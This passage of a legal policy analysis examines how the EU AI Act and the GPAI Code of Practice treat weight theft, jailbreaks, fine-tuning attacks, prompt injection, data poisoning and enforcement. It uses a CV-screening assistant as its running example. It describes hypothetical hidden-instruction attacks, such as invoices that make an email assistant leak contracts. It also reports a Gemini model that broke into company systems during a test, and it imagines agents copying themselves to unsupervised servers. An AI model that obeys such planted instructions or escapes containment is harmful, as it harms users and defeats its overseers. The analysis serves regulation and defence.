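Outsiders can do little to check such statements. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that the laboratories' RAND levels are "not publicly stated anywhere" and could offer only a personal estimate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already follow practices close to the first two levels, at least for research secrets. But the FAR.AI speaker said that laboratories sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops. RAND's SL2 requires companies to store weights only on servers, so a laboratory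 that kept them on laptops would not reach SL2, let alone the SL3 that the Code's minimum implies.

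## Where do jailbreaks and prompt injection fall in the Code?

The Code's Security Goal concerns people who want a copy of the model, whereas someone can jailbreak a chatbot as an ordinary customer, without a copy. Recital 115 lists both model theft and the circumvention of safety measures under cybersecurity. In the Code, Commitment 6, on security, covers unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft, while the circumvention of safety measures comes under Commitment 5, on safety. The European Commission's copy of the Code lists recital 115 as a legal reference for Commitment 6, but only Article 55(1) and recital 114 for Commitment 5. A signatory that wants to show it has dealt with every threat in recital 115 therefore has to point to both commitments.

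The split probably matches how AI companies work, since the people who train a model to refuse requests are seldom the people who guard the servers. A signatory has to name its expected attackers and meet 25 security objectives to protect against theft, but the Code sets no minimum attacker to plan for and no compulsory list of measures against jailbreaks. However, Commitment 5 has no exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one, although a weak model may need few safeguards.

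The draft standard for Article 15 treats prompt injection as an attack. The Code's Safety and Security chapter mentions jailbreaking only twice and prompt injection not at all, so where prompt injection falls in the Code is open to interpretation.

### What Measure 5.1 requires

Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The Code's examples of such pressure are jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. In a fine-tuning attack, someone retrains the model on examples in which it complies with dangerous requests, until it stops refusing them. They can do this with downloaded weights, or sometimes through a service the developer offers for customizing its model.

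The measure gives eight kinds of mitigation as examples. Suppose a laboratory's new model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. The laboratory could remove the relevant research papers from the training data, though the Code's own example of data to filter is material that might teach a model to misreport its reasoning. The laboratory could also train the model to refuse questions about growing the virus, run a separate program that blocks dangerous requests and answers, or give vetted users access before the general public.

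Most companies will want to combine several of these measures, because they fail in different ways. A user may get past refusal training by presenting the request as a scene in a novel, and past a filter by splitting it into several innocent-looking questions. Removing papers from the training data is harder to undo, but it makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers. The Code's recitals encourage methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical abilities.

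Signatories must also take their release strategy into account. A company that runs the model on its own servers can filter every request and suspend accounts that keep trying. If it publishes the weights, it loses these controls and anyone can undo the refusal training, so safety depends almost entirely on what the model never learned. The "sufficiently robust" standard is therefore much harder for open models to meet.

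Staged access creates a different problem. If a programme for vetted users gives biologists answers that the public version refuses, a biologist's login becomes valuable to someone who cannot jailbreak that version. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that biological risk evaluations have mostly concerned ordinary public releases and have covered trusted-access programmes less consistently.

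Under Commitment 5, safeguards are "sufficiently" robust if they keep systemic risks acceptable. A model that could not help make a weapon even with its refusals removed needs little protection against jailbreaks for that risk, while one that could help a great deal needs safeguards that withstand determined attempts to bypass them. Signatories make this judgement themselves, and Measure 7.3 requires them to tell the AI Office which safety mitigations they use, how these meet Measure 5.1 and what their limitations are.

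### Testing the safeguards

Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test whether their safety mitigations work, including against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. The more a company relies on its mitigations, the broader and deeper the testing must be. If a company considers its model acceptable only because the model refuses to discuss viruses, the company must attack those refusals thoroughly. The Model Report compares the model's risks when mitigations are in place with its risks when testers draw out its full abilities, so the AI Office can check how much depends on the refusals.

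Testers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques and consider whether the mitigations work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. For example, a filter that stops every known jailbreak may fail against new ones a few months later.

Ordinary safety tests can't replace this work. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, treats safety under normal use and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties. An earlier version measured a "Resilience Gap", the drop in safety between plain and adversarial requests when the hazards and grading stay the same. For example, a chatbot that refuses 98% of plainly worded dangerous requests but only 60% of disguised ones has a gap of 38 percentage points, while another that also refuses 98% of the plain requests might have almost no gap.

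Leading models differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. In tests published in August, FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, robust to all the jailbreaks it tried. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were susceptible to numerous universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests. The leaderboard attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. The developers of all four models have signed the Safety and Security chapter. The results make it harder for a signatory to argue that better protection is beyond the state of the art, but they do not prove a breach, since a company may rely on other measures, such as monitoring accounts.

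The Code describes the ten professionals who might steal the weights but gives no similar description of a jailbreaker. The nearest equivalent is Appendix 3.2, which requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the "misuse actors" in the signatory's own risk scenarios. A scenario about a lone student therefore requires less skilled testers than one about a terrorist group with a machine-learning engineer. Because the signatory writes the scenarios, it influences how hard the test will be.

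Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor their models after release, and suggests methods such as bug bounties, watching public forums and collecting information on breaches of the rules of use. According to CADE, the AI Office presented ways to do this monitoring with data on how people actually use a model at the July 2026 meeting of signatories. Signatories may not retaliate against independent evaluators who are given access under the measure and follow certain rules. They also normally may not delay publication of a newly found jailbreak for more than 30 business days. The Code does not extend these protections to hobbyists who post jailbreaks online but are not among these evaluators.

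GovAI nevertheless concludes that limited visibility into how companies monitor and respond to new findings on biological risk makes it harder to judge whether safeguards still work after deployment.

### The limit to systemic risks

Commitment 5 is meant to keep systemic risks acceptable, so a successful attack matters under it only if it contributes to such a risk. Appendix 1.4 specifies four risks that every signatory must assess. The examples in the last column of the table below are hypothetical.

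| Specified risk | What it covers | An attack that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons much easier to develop or obtain | A user jailbreaks a chatbot and gets instructions for making a nerve agent |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A user gets an agent past its safeguards, and it keeps copying itself to servers nobody supervises |
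| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure | A criminal group jailbreaks a coding agent and uses it to find flaws in power-grid software |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Text hidden on thousands of websites makes a popular assistant repeat a false story before an election |

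According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), some drafters wanted this list to concentrate on extreme risks, while others wanted it to give equal weight to risks such as those to fundamental rights. They compromised, but the four specified risks largely come from traditional AI safety and barely refer to fundamental rights.

Suppose an outsider emails a firm a fake invoice with a hidden line telling the firm's email assistant to forward the latest contracts to an outside address, and the assistant does so. The firm may lose a great deal of money, but the attack fits none of the four risks. It isn't large-scale, and the attacker didn't use the model to find or exploit flaws in critical systems. It isn't loss of control either, even though the firm no longer directs its assistant. Appendix 1.4 traces that risk to things such as deception, self-replication and a model's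 resistance to having its goals changed, whereas this assistant is following the attacker's instructions.

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, and the Code's examples include risks to privacy and economic security. Each risk must still have three essential characteristics: it must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain. The theft of one firm's contracts does not meet the last two conditions, though other laws may protect the firm.

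The result could change if the hidden line also told the assistant to send the same email to everyone in the firm's address book. Every recipient with the same assistant might then leak its own files and pass the message on. The Code treats speed, chain reactions and great harm caused by a few people as signs of a systemic risk, and this attack could show all three. But a systemic risk must also be linked to advanced capabilities, and a signatory could leave the attack out of its assessment on the grounds that weaker models obey hidden instructions too. The AI Office could answer that people give an assistant free use of their inbox only when its model is capable enough to be useful there. That seems the better reading for an attack on this scale.

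### Does the Code reach the products built on a model?

Some passages in the Code support a broader duty. Recital (b) states that the chapter is relevant only to providers of models, not of AI systems. But it adds that signatories should consider, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the system architecture and other software into which a model may be integrated, because these can affect how well the mitigations work. Under Measure 3.5, a signatory that sells products containing its own model must monitor the model as part of those products. Appendix 3.2 requires evaluations to match the expected conditions of use, including access to tools, so a laboratory that sells an email assistant can't test its model only in a chat window.

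This matters because a hidden instruction can also jailbreak a model. Suppose a laboratory's filter checks what users type but not the documents that its coding agent opens. A criminal could put a request for attack software in a document and ask the agent to follow it. The request would bypass the filter, with the same result as an ordinary jailbreak. Measure 5.1 must cover this case, since its two examples of adversarial pressure are not exhaustive.

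These passages extend what a signatory has to examine, but they don't change which harms count. Monitoring under Measure 3.5 is meant to establish whether systemic risks are still acceptable, and recital (i) ties the whole chapter to that aim. If a laboratory's monitoring shows that hidden invoices regularly fool its email assistant, the laboratory must take this into account in its risk assessment. But if it reasonably concludes that the harm will stay within individual firms, Commitment 5 doesn't oblige it to fix the problem.

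Customers may still benefit, because a filter designed to prevent weapons research by detecting hidden instructions in documents will probably catch some fake invoices too. The examples in Measure 5.1 also include tools that other companies can use to reduce systemic risks. A laboratory could offer such a filter to the makers of email assistants, but the Code does not require it to.

### Adversarial testing under Article 55(1)(a)

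Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must carry out adversarial testing even if they haven't signed the Code. Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act, quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), requires them to evaluate their models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Jailbreaking is an obvious method, and planting instructions in a test document would be another.

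Point (a) is limited to systemic risks, as the Code is, but the word "identifying" gives it some flexibility, because a provider can't tell whether a hidden instruction could spread from firm to firm until somebody has tried it. A provider that markets its model for use in agents would struggle to defend leaving prompt injection out of its tests altogether. Once the tests show only limited, local harm, the provider has done what point (a) requires.

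The article relies on standardised protocols, but few exist. The JRC, the Commission's in-house research centre, says safety benchmarks for the four specified risks are still being developed. It proposes combining capability tests with safety benchmarks and reserving the more rigorous and costly evaluations for some models. Until such methods are settled, providers have considerable freedom to design their own tests.

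### Work on agents in 2026

The AI Office has said little about how the Code applies to prompt injection. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its AI Act Service Desk, confirms that the rules for models and systems also apply to agents. It lists the parts of the Code most relevant to them, including the appendix entries on tool access, human oversight and interaction with other AI systems. It also cites the point in Measure 5.1 on safe "ecosystems" of agents, which suggests model identification, special communication protocols and incident monitoring. The answer does not mention prompt injection and describes the Commission's thinking as preliminary. It reports that one lot of a call for tenders on AI safety is dedicated to evaluating the safety and security of agents.

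Other bodies have only begun to work on the subject. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Advisory Forum, which brings together outside interests to advise on the AI Act, discussed agents as a possible topic on 16 November. A week later, the Scientific Panel of independent experts discussed the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). The panel had also contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that breached containment.

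Those incidents have drawn attention to agents that cross boundaries without any outsider planting an instruction. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes one case in which a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing login details. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that regulators should clarify which mitigations they could require, perhaps including limits on internet access until a company has solved its safety problems. Such limits would also protect against prompt injection, because an agent cannot read instructions hidden in web pages it cannot open.

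In October 2026 the European Commission's digital department published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, and turns part of it into a detailed checklist. No comparable report on Commitment 5 appears to exist yet, so signatories still have to decide for themselves how much robustness is enough and whether to test for prompt injections such as an instruction hidden in an invoice.

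## Which duty applies when a model is built into a product?

Most people use a laboratory's model inside another company's product, so a single attack can involve Article 15, Article 55 and several laws outside the AI Act. Suppose a software vendor sells an assistant for screening CVs. The assistant sends each CV over the internet to a laboratory's model with systemic risk, which summarises the candidate's experience. The vendor has also downloaded a smaller open model and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 20,000 past hiring decisions. This copy runs on the vendor's own servers and scores each candidate. An employer buys the assistant, and its recruiters use it in a web browser.

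### Who is the provider of what?

The laboratory is the provider of its model, the vendor is the provider of a high-risk AI system, and the employer is a deployer. The vendor's system is high-risk because point 4(a) of Annex III lists recruitment. Leaving the final decision to a recruiter doesn't necessarily change this. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a system may still be high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance.

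It is less obvious whether fine-tuning also makes the vendor the provider of a general-purpose model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) cites recital 97, under which developers can fine-tune a model into a new one, and the definition of a provider in Article 3(3). Read literally, these provisions could turn thousands of small software companies into model providers. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models avoid this with an indicative threshold. A company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

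The vendor is far below that threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, that the model processes. If the open model has 8 billion parameters and the vendor fine-tunes it with three passes over 20,000 records of 1,500 tokens each, fine-tuning takes about 4 × 10^18 operations. If training the original took 10^24 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^23, more than 75,000 times what the vendor used. A company that exceeded the threshold would take on the duties for general-purpose models, but only for its modification. If the original posed systemic risk, the company would also have to protect the modified weights under Article 55.

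Companies can also change roles after the sale. Under Article 25(1), a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the naming rule to a distributor of medical software. A recruitment agency that resells the CV assistant under its own brand likewise takes over the duties in Article 15. An employer that sets up a general office chatbot to rank applicants also takes on those duties, perhaps without realising it.

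The chatbot's seller has a reason to prevent this. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the high-risk duties apply to sellers of multi-purpose systems unless they consistently exclude high-risk uses in their documentation, marketing and contracts, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

### The laws on conventional cybersecurity

A thief can guess a password without knowing anything about AI. Four other EU laws cover security against this kind of attack, and they apply to different companies.

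The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people and has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, with measures such as encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing. It binds the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and any processor that handles the data for the controller. The employer is the controller of the CVs, and the vendor is its processor. The laboratory receives the text of each CV, so it is normally a further processor. Article 28 requires the vendor to pass the data protection obligations on to the laboratory by contract. If the vendor trains its own model on past hiring records, it is probably a controller too.

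The NIS2 Directive (Directive (EU) 2022/2555) generally covers organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing that have at least 50 employees, or both turnover and a balance sheet above EUR 10 million. Article 21 requires them to manage risks to their networks and information systems, with measures such as access control and attention to their suppliers' security. Member states had to apply these rules from 18 October 2024, though many were late in passing the necessary laws.

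NIS2 does not list AI developers as a sector. The laboratory and the vendor might still count as cloud providers, because a recital lists software delivered over the internet as a form of cloud computing. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 sets out detailed security measures for cloud providers. However, a vendor with 30 employees and a modest turnover would normally fall outside the directive.

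In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR and NIS2. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating them when the AI Act amendment entered into force in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products, not their makers' networks. Most of its requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Under Annex I, reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025), products must control who can access them, come without known exploitable vulnerabilities and, in general, have secure default settings.

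Whether this law covers the CV assistant depends on how recruiters use it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises Commission guidance of 27 July 2026, under which the law covers software that customers can run on their own systems, for instance after downloading it. Software that runs remotely regularly falls outside the law's scope, so the law probably does not cover the browser version of the assistant.

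If the vendor added a desktop program, the law would cover that program as a product. It would also cover the vendor's servers if the program could not perform one of its functions without them. It probably would not cover the laboratory's model, because the vendor did not design it or have it designed. But the vendor would have to exercise due diligence over the components it integrates, including open-source ones.

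This distinction matters for the shortcut in the AI Act's new Article 42(3), which refers to Article 12(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024). The shortcut applies only if the product meets the security requirements in Part I of that regulation's Annex I, the manufacturer's processes meet the vulnerability-handling rules in Part II, and the EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. Because of the last condition, a vendor that takes the shortcut must still show that its assistant can withstand hidden instructions.

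The shortcut covers only cybersecurity. Accuracy and robustness remain under Article 15, and the conformity assessment follows Article 43 of the AI Act (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Under Article 43, vendors of recruitment tools assess their own systems. The Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements start nine days after Article 15 begins to apply to CV screening, so the vendor may have to comply with Article 15 directly at first.

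Harmonised standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are no further along than those for the AI Act. As of July 2026 the Official Journal had not cited any for the Cyber Resilience Act, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 40000-1-1*, which covers the vocabulary for those standards, was still a draft.

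The vendor could also use the Cybersecurity Act certificates that Article 42(2) of the AI Act accepts, but only to the extent that they cover the requirements of Article 15. The EU's first certification scheme, EUCC, covers products such as chips and smart cards. An EUCC certificate might help show that a login device is secure, but it would provide little evidence about how a language model processes a CV.

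### The seven attacks

The table applies these rules to the browser version of the assistant. A version that recruiters install would also come under the Cyber Resilience Act from 11 December 2027.

| Attack | Duty | Who has the duty | From when | Technical document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the laboratory's weights | AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Laboratory | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models on the market before then | Code of Practice, Commitment 6 and Appendix 4 |
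| Theft of the vendor's fine-tuned weights | Arguably AI Act, Article 15(1); GDPR, Article 32, if the weights contain personal data | Vendor | AI Act: 2 December 2027; GDPR: already applies | None under the AI Act; general information security standards |
| Copying the vendor's model through repeated queries | AI Act, Article 15(5) | Vendor | 2 December 2027 | Draft prEN 18282, clause 10.4 |
| Instructions hidden in a CV | AI Act, Article 15(5) | Vendor | 2 December 2027 | Draft prEN 18282, probably clause 10.6 |
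| Poisoned fine-tuning data | AI Act, Articles 10 and 15(5) | Vendor | 2 December 2027 | Draft prEN 18282, clause 10.1, and draft prEN 18284 on data sets |
| Theft of a vendor administrator's password | GDPR, Article 32; NIS2, Article 21, if the vendor is in scope; AI Act, Article 15, if the thief can alter rankings | Vendor; under the GDPR also the employer, which must choose a secure processor | GDPR and NIS2: already apply; AI Act: 2 December 2027 | Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 for cloud providers; otherwise general standards |
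| Hidden instructions sent to an assistant that only sorts email | No AI Act cybersecurity duty for the system; GDPR, Article 32, if personal data are at risk | The firm using the assistant and its vendor | Already applies | None required; prEN 18282 is optional |

### Where the duties overlap

The stolen password involves the most laws. If an administrator at the vendor enters a password on a fake login page, the thief can read every CV, change the models' instructions and download the fine-tuned weights. The GDPR covers the access to the CVs. Changing the instructions alters the system's outputs, so Article 15(5) also applies if the thief exploited a vulnerability in the system. If one password was enough to control every ranking, the lack of a second check is itself a vulnerability. This weakens any argument by the vendor that the mistake was human and the system worked as designed.

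Each law addresses a different risk from the same theft. The GDPR concerns the people whose CVs the vendor holds, NIS2 concerns the vendor's services and networks, and Article 15 concerns the AI system and those it affects. Multi-factor authentication would help the vendor comply with all three. The overlap therefore probably adds more paperwork than engineering work, if the vendor keeps one risk assessment and uses it for each law.

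Two articles of the AI Act cover poisoned data. Article 10 requires suitable training data, and Article 15(5) requires measures against tampering with those data. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282 defines fine-tuning data as a subset of training data, so a vendor following the draft can't claim that the rules cover only a model's original training. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists a separate draft, prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of data sets. False hiring records from one employer would therefore raise questions under both drafts.

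The vendor must also take measures against model poisoning, even if only the person who published the altered open model knows about the alteration. If someone tampers with the laboratory's training data instead, the Code's Appendix 4.4 applies to the laboratory. The vendor can't inspect those data, but its Article 15 duty covers the whole assistant, so it must still test how the laboratory's model behaves inside its product.

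Copying through queries can also affect both companies. A competitor that opens an employer account to copy the vendor's scoring model also sees summaries written by the laboratory's model, so it can imitate that model too. All the requests seem to the laboratory to come from the vendor, so the vendor is better placed to notice the strange account. A limit on queries would protect both models.

The laboratory has only a weak duty to prevent this kind of copying, which Commitment 6 of the Code probably doesn't cover. A competitor who copies a model's ability to summarise CVs also gains little that could pose a systemic risk.

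### How information passes between the companies

The vendor needs information from the laboratory to meet its own duties. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(b) has required the laboratory to provide the vendor with documentation. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, input and output formats, and training data. The list doesn't mention resistance to hidden instructions. The general duty to explain the model's limitations should cover a known vulnerability to them, but the laboratory decides how much detail to give.

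Signatories of the Code's Transparency chapter also promise to supply further information that companies building on their models need, normally within 14 days of a request. A vendor could ask how often hidden instructions succeeded in the laboratory's tests. The laboratory may refuse to disclose trade secrets, and it may worry that detailed results would help attackers.

Article 25(4) also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, specifying the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the AI Act. The European Union's 2026 amendment added AI models to the supplies this covers, which makes clear that the laboratory must make such an agreement. For CV screening, Articles 15 and 25 both apply from 2 December 2027.

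The article does not specify what security terms the agreement must contain. The vendor would want advance notice before the laboratory replaces the model, so that it can retest its filters. It would also want permission to attack the model in tests, since the laboratory might otherwise mistake its red team for real attackers and suspend the account. A small vendor has little power to negotiate such terms with a large laboratory, though the AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, which could help.

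Article 53(2) exempts providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, from the documentation duty in Article 53(1)(b), unless the model poses systemic risk. But the open-source exemption in Article 25(4) excludes general-purpose models. Read literally, these provisions mean that the developer of an open model need not give the vendor any documentation, but must make a written agreement with it on the necessary information. The developer may not know that the vendor has downloaded its model. The licence might serve as the agreement, although standard licences rarely oblige the developer to help. The Commission's future guidelines on Article 25 could settle this.

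If another company takes over as provider under Article 25(1), the amended Article 25(2) gives that company more specific rights. For example, when a recruitment agency rebrands the assistant, the vendor must supply the agency with sufficient technical documentation, report known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing, where relevant. A weakness to hidden instructions is a failure mode, so the agency may have a stronger right to learn about it from the vendor than the vendor had from the laboratory.

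The original provider does not have to help under Article 25(2) if it has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. If an office chatbot's terms rule out high-risk use and an employer uses it to rank job applicants, the employer therefore has full responsibility under Article 15 and no right to the seller's help.

The vendor must in turn inform the employer. Besides the instructions for use, the employer needs information for its data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data. Gardhouse and colleagues infer that the system's provider must get the relevant information from the model's provider to pass on. The employer could then learn, for example, that applicants' CVs go to the laboratory's servers.

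### What the duties leave uncovered

The rules protect the vendor's fine-tuned model much less than the laboratory's, although both companies keep valuable weights on a server. The Code sets out detailed security measures for the laboratory. Any duty on the vendor to secure its weights depends on a disputed reading of Article 15, and the draft standard leaves out server security. The difference makes sense for the most dangerous uses, because an attacker could download the original open model for free.

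The difference makes less sense for the applicants, since a thief could use the weights to work out how to raise a CV's score. The model may also have memorised parts of the hiring records. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, found that a model trained on personal data is not necessarily anonymous. If someone could recover names or work histories from the weights, Article 32 of the GDPR would require the vendor to secure the model. If the vendor removed all personal details before training, Article 32 would no longer require this, but a thief could still use the weights to learn how to raise a CV's score.

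The vendor has the duty under Article 15 to address hidden instructions, but only the laboratory can retrain its model to ignore them. Article 55 requires the laboratory to address them only where they contribute to a systemic risk, and one applicant's trick does not. The vendor can reduce the damage without the laboratory's help. Nannini and colleagues discuss using controls outside the generative model to minimize an agent's privileges. For example, ordinary software could accept only a number between 0 and 100 from the scoring model and discard everything else. A hidden instruction might still raise the score, but it couldn't make the assistant email a job offer.

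The email assistant has the same weakness, but the AI Act imposes no cybersecurity duty for it. Suppose it sorts incoming messages into folders, and a criminal sends one with a hidden line telling it to put all warnings from the bank's fraud department into the junk folder. The vendor could have built the assistant on the same laboratory model and could protect it with the same filter, but Article 15 does not require the filter. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard allows its own use for systems that are not high-risk. Following it would be voluntary and would give no presumption of conformity, because Article 15 does not apply to the assistant.

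The GDPR fills part of this gap. If the assistant could forward messages and a hidden instruction made it send customer files to a stranger, Article 32 would clearly be relevant, since it covers unauthorised disclosure. Moving the bank's warnings is a harder case. It might make personal data unavailable to the person who needs them, but the main harm is a fraud that nobody stopped, which the GDPR was not written to prevent.

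Small changes to the email assistant could make it high-risk. According to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the exemption in Article 6(3) can cover preparatory tasks such as classifying documents, but not profiling. An assistant that files job applications by vacancy number might therefore be exempt, but one that sorts applicants into "strong" and "weak" candidates probably would not be. Article 15 would then require its vendor to protect it against the same hidden line.

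A small vendor that offers its product only through the browser faces the fewest rules on conventional security. It may be too small for NIS2, and its product is probably outside the Cyber Resilience Act. That leaves the GDPR and whatever part of Article 15 covers the underlying servers. The GDPR protects CVs substantially, because nearly everything in them is personal data. It would provide less protection if the vendor's high-risk system controlled part of a power grid and handled hardly any personal data. In that case, though, the grid operator's own NIS2 duties should lead it to examine the vendor's security.

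The timing leaves another gap, because the vendor has no duty under Article 15 until 2 December 2027 and can keep selling older versions after that as long as their design doesn't change significantly. The laboratory could withdraw the model behind the assistant and force the vendor to switch to a newer one, and it is unclear from the amendment whether switching models is a significant change in design. A replacement that reads CVs differently and has different weaknesses probably should count, but a routine update from the laboratory is harder to classify.

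## How are the duties enforced, and what must be reported?

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, so a laboratory whose model weights are stolen answers to the Commission. The vendor of a CV-screening assistant built on the same model answers to a market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale in its country, if an applicant tricks the assistant. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and used them within weeks. The national authorities cannot enforce Article 15 until it starts to apply in December 2027.

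### The Commission's powers over model providers

The Commission normally starts by demanding documents and information under Article 91. If the replies leave doubts about compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93 it can request corrective measures, including the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model.

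*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the practical rules. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and any access that the provider's employees have. An evaluation can therefore cover the servers as well as the model's answers.

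Such access is also a security risk, because an expert who can read the weights can leak them. The Commission must therefore assess an expert's information security before appointing them. It can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Logs help a company notice when somebody is copying its weights, so a provider could reasonably ask to keep the alarms for bulk copying on.

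Article 101, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101) — Penalties*, lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Besides breaches of the Act itself, it can fine a provider for ignoring an information request, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out a corrective measure.

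Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply. In urgent cases, it can temporarily keep a model off the market even before it opens proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and a breach seems likely at first sight. A company that builds on a model can also complain to the Commission about the model's provider. For example, the vendor of the CV assistant could complain if the laboratory withheld documentation.

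As adopted in 2024, Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but it doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the cybersecurity duty. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so it would probably have to evaluate a model before requesting better protection of its weights. It can fine a provider for breaching Article 55 without an evaluation.

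### National authorities and high-risk systems

Member states set the penalties for breaches of the high-risk rules, within the limits of Article 99. For most breaches, including a provider's failure to meet Article 15, the maximum is EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A vendor with a turnover of EUR 4 million could therefore be fined at most EUR 120,000 for failing to protect its CV assistant against hidden instructions. In some countries the courts impose these fines instead of the authority, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, so fines for the same weakness may vary by country.

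The 2026 amendment moved responsibility for some systems from the national authorities to the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has had exclusive responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. This responsibility also covers AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

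*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists exceptions for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and for systems for courts, police, border authorities and financial institutions. National authorities supervise all of these. Recruitment isn't among them, so the AI Office would probably supervise a CV assistant if the laboratory sold its own. But CADE also mentions "certain" high-risk systems from Annex III, which includes recruitment, so there is some doubt.

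Two competing CV assistants could therefore have different supervisors. For the laboratory's product, the AI Office could compare the laboratory's own tests for hidden instructions with the behaviour of the finished assistant. A national authority investigating the vendor can't inspect the laboratory's model directly, but under Article 75 it can ask the AI Office for help if it can't get the information it needs about the model.

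### What signing the Code changes

The Commission's list of signatories includes large developers that signed all three chapters, such as OpenAI and Google, and smaller ones, such as Aleph Alpha and Cohere. xAI signed only part of the Code, and Meta did not sign it. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the first signatories in August 2025.

All of these companies have the same legal duties if their models pose systemic risk, but signing the Code changes how they prove that they comply. According to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the AI Office concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code. It expects other providers to explain their own measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and may send them more requests for information and access. Under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments under a code into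 account when it sets a fine.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, describes the Code as a way to create a presumption of compliance. The 2026 amendment rules out such a presumption, but her main criticism doesn't depend on it. She argues that the Code lets providers define what is relevant and how to describe it, so the AI Office enforces definitions it has little power over. She proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points at which providers make such judgements. For weight security, the list could include the choice of which attackers a Security Goal treats as "expected". The Office could then see which providers had left out state hackers and ask them why.

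### When an incident is serious

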